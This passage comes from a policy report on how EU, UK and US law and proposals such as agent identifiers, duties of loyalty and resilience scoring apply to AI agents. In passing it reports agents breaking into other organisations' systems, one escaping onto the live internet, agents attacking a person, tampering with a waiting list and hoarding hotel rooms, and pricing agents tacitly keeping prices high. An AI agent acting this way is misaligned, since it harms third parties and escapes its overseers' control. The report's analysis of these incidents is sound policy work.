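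It is also unclear how many organisations follow the frameworks. One of IMDA's simplest recommendations is to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, but most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined had no documented practice of doing so by default. Their data end three weeks before Singapore launched its framework, so they are a baseline for measuring later changes. The experts in Singapore concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and called for stronger incentives to use them. The Berkeley researchers warn that competition may lead some companies to neglect risk management.

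Singapore is trying to make testing more consistent. In October 2026, after reports of agents acting in unintended ways, it released a starter kit for testing agents (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, 2026). It also announced an accreditation scheme for companies that test AI (AsiaOne, *No single safeguard is sufficient*, 2026). Accredited testers could provide more independent evidence, especially if they published how often agents failed before and after an organisation added a control.

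Singapore's government is still revising its approach. In October, it said it was strengthening its frameworks for increasingly autonomous agents (CNA, *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*, 2026). In November, it was working with industry, regulators and other countries on further safeguards and standards (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026). A test for social harms would have to measure effects beyond the agent and its user. For the recruitment assistant, it could compare the prospects of equally qualified applicants before and after employers adopted the agent, including applicants who never knew it had ranked them.

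## Which laws and proposals reach the harms that those frameworks leave out?

Unlike voluntary advice, a law can bind every competitor, but most laws that apply to agents deal with a specific wrong, such as deceiving a customer or abusing a dominant market position. They therefore cover manipulation and undisclosed AI better than dependence or a gradual concentration of power.

### Manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The Act's wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, sets four main conditions for the ban. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must aim to materially distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their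 ability to make an informed decision. The person must make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm to them or to others, or be reasonably likely to.

A breach can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *Chapter II*, an online guide to the Act. DLA Piper (2025) explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, nobody has to prove that a human meant to deceive, only that the system used the techniques. This matters for agents because training can produce manipulation that no person planned.

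The ban's requirement of significant harm excludes most everyday cases. Suppose an agent falsely warns a traveller that only one room is left, and she pays 15 euros too much. The agent deceived her and changed her decision, but losing 15 euros is hardly significant harm. If it did this to 200,000 travellers, they would lose 3 million euros in total. The ban's wording includes harm to a "group of persons", so a regulator might try to add the losses together, but it is uncertain whether the ban allows this. An agent that used similar tricks to move a pensioner's savings into a failing fund would much more clearly cause significant harm.

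The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, gives more weight to scale. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models should assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Harmful manipulation here means that a model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act obliges these developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. The code applies to the model's developer, so it does little about a booking site that instructs an ordinary model to favour one hotel chain.

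Consumer law has a lower threshold for harm. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading claims and omissions that are likely to change an average consumer's decision, even if the loss is small. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair practices. Under its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people can count as a substantial injury.

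| Rule | Whom it binds | What an enforcer must show | Does it cover the false "one room left" warning? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Providers and deployers | Manipulation, a changed decision and significant harm | Probably not |
| AI Act duties on systemic risk, with the code of practice | Developers of the most capable models | Failure to assess or reduce the risk of large-scale manipulation | Not by itself |
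| EU consumer law | Businesses dealing with consumers | A misleading claim or omission likely to change a purchase | Yes |
| US consumer law | Most businesses | A misleading claim that matters to consumers, or a substantial injury they can't reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh | Probably |

Consumer law also has gaps. It mainly targets hidden advertising and misleading information, but in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a persuasive assistant sold nearly as many sponsored books when it disclosed the sponsorship as when it didn't. Consumer law also doesn't cover political persuasion. And because the directive protects decisions by consumers, it is unclear how the law would apply if a hotel's website misled a traveller's AI agent and the traveller never saw the page.

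### Dependence

Someone who forgets how to compare fares because her agent always does it has no obvious legal claim, since she wanted the service and nobody misled her. The closest rules address over-trust in AI systems. For high-risk uses such as hiring, the AI Act requires systems that people can oversee effectively, and it mentions automation bias. But these duties protect the people affected by a decision, not the skills of the person overseeing it. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 also postponed the duties by 16 months for uses such as hiring, to December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

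Emotional dependence gets slightly more attention. Article 5 of the EU AI Act also bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities to distort their behaviour, but Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the distortion must go beyond "lawful persuasion". The ban requires significant harm, and it is hard to prove that a chatbot caused the harm when the user may already have been lonely.

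The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) call for repeated reminders that a system is AI where users may become attached to or dependent on it. These reminders may help users who are confused about what they are talking to, but most people attached to a companion chatbot already know it is AI.

California's law on companion chatbots also requires the bots to remind children to take a break at least every three hours. The law excludes bots that only provide customer service, so it probably wouldn't cover an airline's booking agent.

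Consumer law can also help if a company misleads people about these risks. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 for allegedly misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. A company that described the risks honestly would be harder to sue on this ground, even if its users became just as dependent.

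### Knowing that one is dealing with an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design systems that tell people they are interacting with AI. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines explain how this duty applies to agents. An agent that makes bookings or handles correspondence must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider can't predict whether the agent will encounter a person, the agent should make this disclosure whenever an encounter is reasonably likely. A hotel clerk who receives an agent's email should see a clear label, such as one at the top of the message. A notice in the terms and conditions or a vague word such as "assistant" is not enough.

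To enforce the rule, a regulator has to show that the system interacts directly with people and that its design fails to inform them that they are dealing with an AI. The rule doesn't apply where this is obvious, but the guidelines limit that exception to cases that leave almost no doubt. A coding tool available only to professional programmers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot doesn't.

The duty does not cover messages between machines that are not meant to reach a person, so a traveller's agent can haggle with a hotel's agent without disclosing anything to the hotel's staff. It also does not cover AI text that a person passes on. If 50,000 residents each ask an agent for a letter about the street closure and send it themselves, the council receives 50,000 unlabelled letters.

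The Act also exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity from its separate rule for deployers that publish AI text on matters of public interest. The hobbyist behind an agent like the one that attacked Shambaugh might therefore owe no such duty. The agent's provider still would, even if it gave the software away under an open-source licence, unless it supplied only a component of an AI system.

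Disclosure also does not help a job applicant whom an agent ranks but never contacts. A separate provision, which the guidelines mention in a footnote, requires deployers of high-risk systems to tell people when AI makes or assists in decisions about them. This duty is among those postponed to December 2027.

### Personal data

If a traveller asks an AI agent to request a ground-floor room and the agent tells the hotel about her mother's illness, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may apply. It requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data and stronger grounds for using health data. The regulation exempts people managing their own household affairs, but not the companies that supply their tools. It is hard to decide who is responsible for the disclosure, because the traveller asked only for the room and the company's agent chose what to write.

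Three European regulators published their views on agents in 2026. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office said in January that organisations remain responsible for data protection in the agents they develop or use. It warned against defining an agent's purpose so broadly that it could justify almost any use of data. Spain's regulator, the AEPD, issued more practical guidance in February on matters such as controlling what an agent remembers.

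The French regulator, the CNIL, was more tentative in its July note, written with the French AI and Digital Council. The note discusses where agents might strain the GDPR and which measures might help. According to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*, it is exploratory and does not set definitive expectations or announce further guidance.

The law on automated decisions also differs between Britain and the EU. The GDPR generally bars fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, unless the person consents, a contract requires the decision or a law allows it. Britain loosened this rule in 2025, so companies there can use such decisions more widely if they offer safeguards such as human review. An agent that rejects loan applications by itself would be easier to run lawfully in Britain than in Spain or France, provided it did not use sensitive data.

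### What competition law can and cannot reach

Competition law mainly works by banning price-fixing between competitors, stopping dominant companies from abusing their position, and letting authorities block mergers. None of these makes it illegal for a company to be powerful, so a developer would break no competition rule if its model ran most of the world's agents because customers preferred it.

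A large shop that blocked every agent except its own could be abusing a dominant position. Under EU law, the Commission would have to show that the shop was dominant, which courts usually presume if its market share is at least 50%. It would also have to show that the block could shut out rivals, and answer the shop's argument that outside agents were a security risk. The Commission opened a similar case in December 2025, over Meta's restrictions on rival AI providers in WhatsApp. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, by contrast, has so far depended on hacking and contract law.

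Such cases can also be slow. The Commission opened its investigation into Google's treatment of rival shopping services in 2010, and the EU's highest court did not uphold the fine until 2024. The Digital Markets Act is meant to avoid this delay by imposing duties on very large platforms in advance. Its list of services includes virtual assistants, but the duties normally apply only if a service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and meets other conditions.

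The ban on price-fixing may also fail to cover harm from pricing agents, because it requires an agreement or at least coordination between companies. If two sellers' agents kept prices high without being told to cooperate, as those tested by Fish and colleagues did, an authority might find no agreement to punish.

Competition law covers other forms of concentrated power even less. It may allow five competing lenders to use the same model, even though all five then reject the same applicants. It also does not address what happens if governments come to depend less on citizens' work and taxes. Tax law, labour law and constitutional limits on government are better suited to that problem.

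### The current investigations

The European Commission and the FTC are examining OpenAI and Anthropic, mainly because their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The office's first requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

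The European Commission is preparing formal investigations that could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission has only sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic and is assessing their replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

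The main legal obstacle is the AI Act's exemption for research. According to the European Commission's transparency guidelines, the Act excludes testing before a product's release but not testing in real-world conditions. An agent that escapes onto the live internet affects the real world, but its developer can argue that it never planned a real-world test. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission loses this argument, the Act will barely apply to some of the best-documented harm that agents have done to third parties.

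The FTC sent each company a demand of more than 50 pages in October. It asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and on 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The agency is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, so it could compare what the companies told customers about safety with what they knew. Neither inquiry is known to focus on dependence or concentrated power. These slower harms rarely have a date, a victim and a log file for a regulator to examine, as a break-in does.

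### Identifiers and registers for agents

Several proposals would help enforcers by making agents easier to trace. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) examines identifiers that would show when an agent is involved in an interaction and could link to information about the system and the people responsible for it. A regulator with access to a register of agents could identify which lenders relied on the same model.

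Identifiers mainly address lost trust and unclear responsibility. They would not stop a dishonest operator from running an agent without one, but websites could refuse unidentified agents or limit what they can do. The European Commission's guidelines suggest one way to issue identifiers, through the EU's planned digital wallets, which could hold verifiable proof of an agent's identity and permissions.

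The most serious objection to agent identifiers is that they could enable surveillance. If a woman's agent used the same identifier to contact an abortion clinic, a trade union and a divorce lawyer, anyone who combined their records could learn a great deal about her. Even the existing duty to disclose whom an agent acts for could endanger her if it asked about places in a women's refuge on her behalf. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the risk to privacy.

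A safer design would give the agent a different identifier for each website and allow the registrar to reveal the user's name only under a court order. This is similar to the schemes for proof of personhood. But the registrar would hold a list of everyone's agents, which hackers or a repressive government might obtain. Requiring a user's name only for agents that can spend large sums or publish material would reduce this danger but would leave some harm untraceable.

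### A duty of loyalty to the user

Lawyers and trustees must put the interests of the people they serve before their own, and some legal scholars want similar duties for technology companies. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose that companies should not design products or use the data people entrust to them in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. Applied to agents, this duty would cover manipulation and some kinds of dependence. A user would have to show only that the provider had put its own interests ahead of hers, not that it had deceived her or caused significant harm.

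The duty would cost providers income. In the earlier example of 10 million travellers, 3.2 million booked a chain that paid the provider 20 euros a booking, or 64 million euros in total. A provider that gave up this commission would have to charge each traveller 6.40 euros to replace it. Many people might prefer a free agent with a known bias, and the law could let them choose one, but providers would then have a reason to get everyone to click "agree".

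It can also be hard to say what loyalty requires. An agent that refuses to write a user's messages to her partner may be protecting her independence or just being unhelpful. The duty would need limits that protect third parties, since the agents that held spare hotel rooms were loyal to their users at others' expense.

### A right to send an agent

The access rights proposed by Pattison and colleagues are meant to limit the power of online platforms. A platform could refuse a customer's authorised agent only to prevent a concrete harm. The EU has had a narrower version in banking since 2018, when banks were first required to let licensed companies read a customer's account data or start a payment if the customer agrees. These companies must identify themselves to the bank, which suggests that a right of access for agents would probably need identifiers too.

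Platforms would bear the cost of extra traffic and new routes for fraud. They would also lose advertising income, which they might recover by raising prices. The right would be most valuable where customers have few alternatives, so lawmakers could limit it to the largest platforms and spare small hotels the expense.

### Scoring companies on society's resilience

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* takes a different approach, judging how much companies help society withstand failures. It adapts a method first tried on Australia and uses 16 indicators. Four concern vulnerability, such as how widely a company's agents are used and how much autonomy they have. Four concern coping with a failure, for example by stopping an agent or repairing the damage it caused. The other eight concern longer-term adaptation, which includes reporting incidents publicly and providing tools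 to defend against cyberattacks.

The researchers tested the method on Microsoft, which publishes an unusual amount about how it governs AI. They searched 21 public documents for 306 keywords, read the matching passages and kept 142 that fitted an indicator. Coverage was strongest where safety also helped to sell products, as with agent identities, testing and security tools. It was weaker on emergency shutdowns, compensation for people harmed, disclosure of incidents and limits that Microsoft would commit to in advance. Microsoft required internal notification of many of the most serious uses but did not ban them.

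The number of passages was a poor measure of what Microsoft had promised. Risk thresholds had the most passages, 25, and error correction had 15, yet firm limits and remedies for victims were among the weak points. If scores were based on passage counts, companies could raise theirs by writing more. The researchers read the passages for actual commitments and did not score Microsoft.

The method is inexpensive, and lawmakers could use it to find where companies have little commercial reason to act. But it relies on public documents, so it can't show whether Microsoft does what it describes or has safeguards it hasn't published. The researchers have not yet tested whether different people would code the passages in the same way, or whether companies with better coverage have fewer incidents. None of the indicators directly measures manipulation or the distribution of income, so even a reliable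 version would miss much of the problem.

### Do these rules favour large companies?

Rules can concentrate power further if only large companies can afford to follow them. If registering and auditing an agent costs 500,000 euros, a company with 5 million euros in yearly sales would spend 10% of its sales on it, while a company with 5 billion would spend 0.01%. The small company might leave the market or build its product on the large one's platform. A register of agents could also concentrate power if the biggest developers controlled who received an identifier.

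The size of this effect depends on how the rule is designed. The Digital Markets Act applies only to very large platforms, and the AI Act applies its systemic-risk duties only to the most capable models. A right of access would mainly help newcomers, because established shops could no longer block their agents. Exempting small operators from identifier rules is harder, because a register that left them out would have missed the agents that attacked Shambaugh and tampered with the gym's waiting list. A public registrar could issue basic identifiers for free so that hobbyists could still afford to run agents online, but taxpayers would then pay for the checks.
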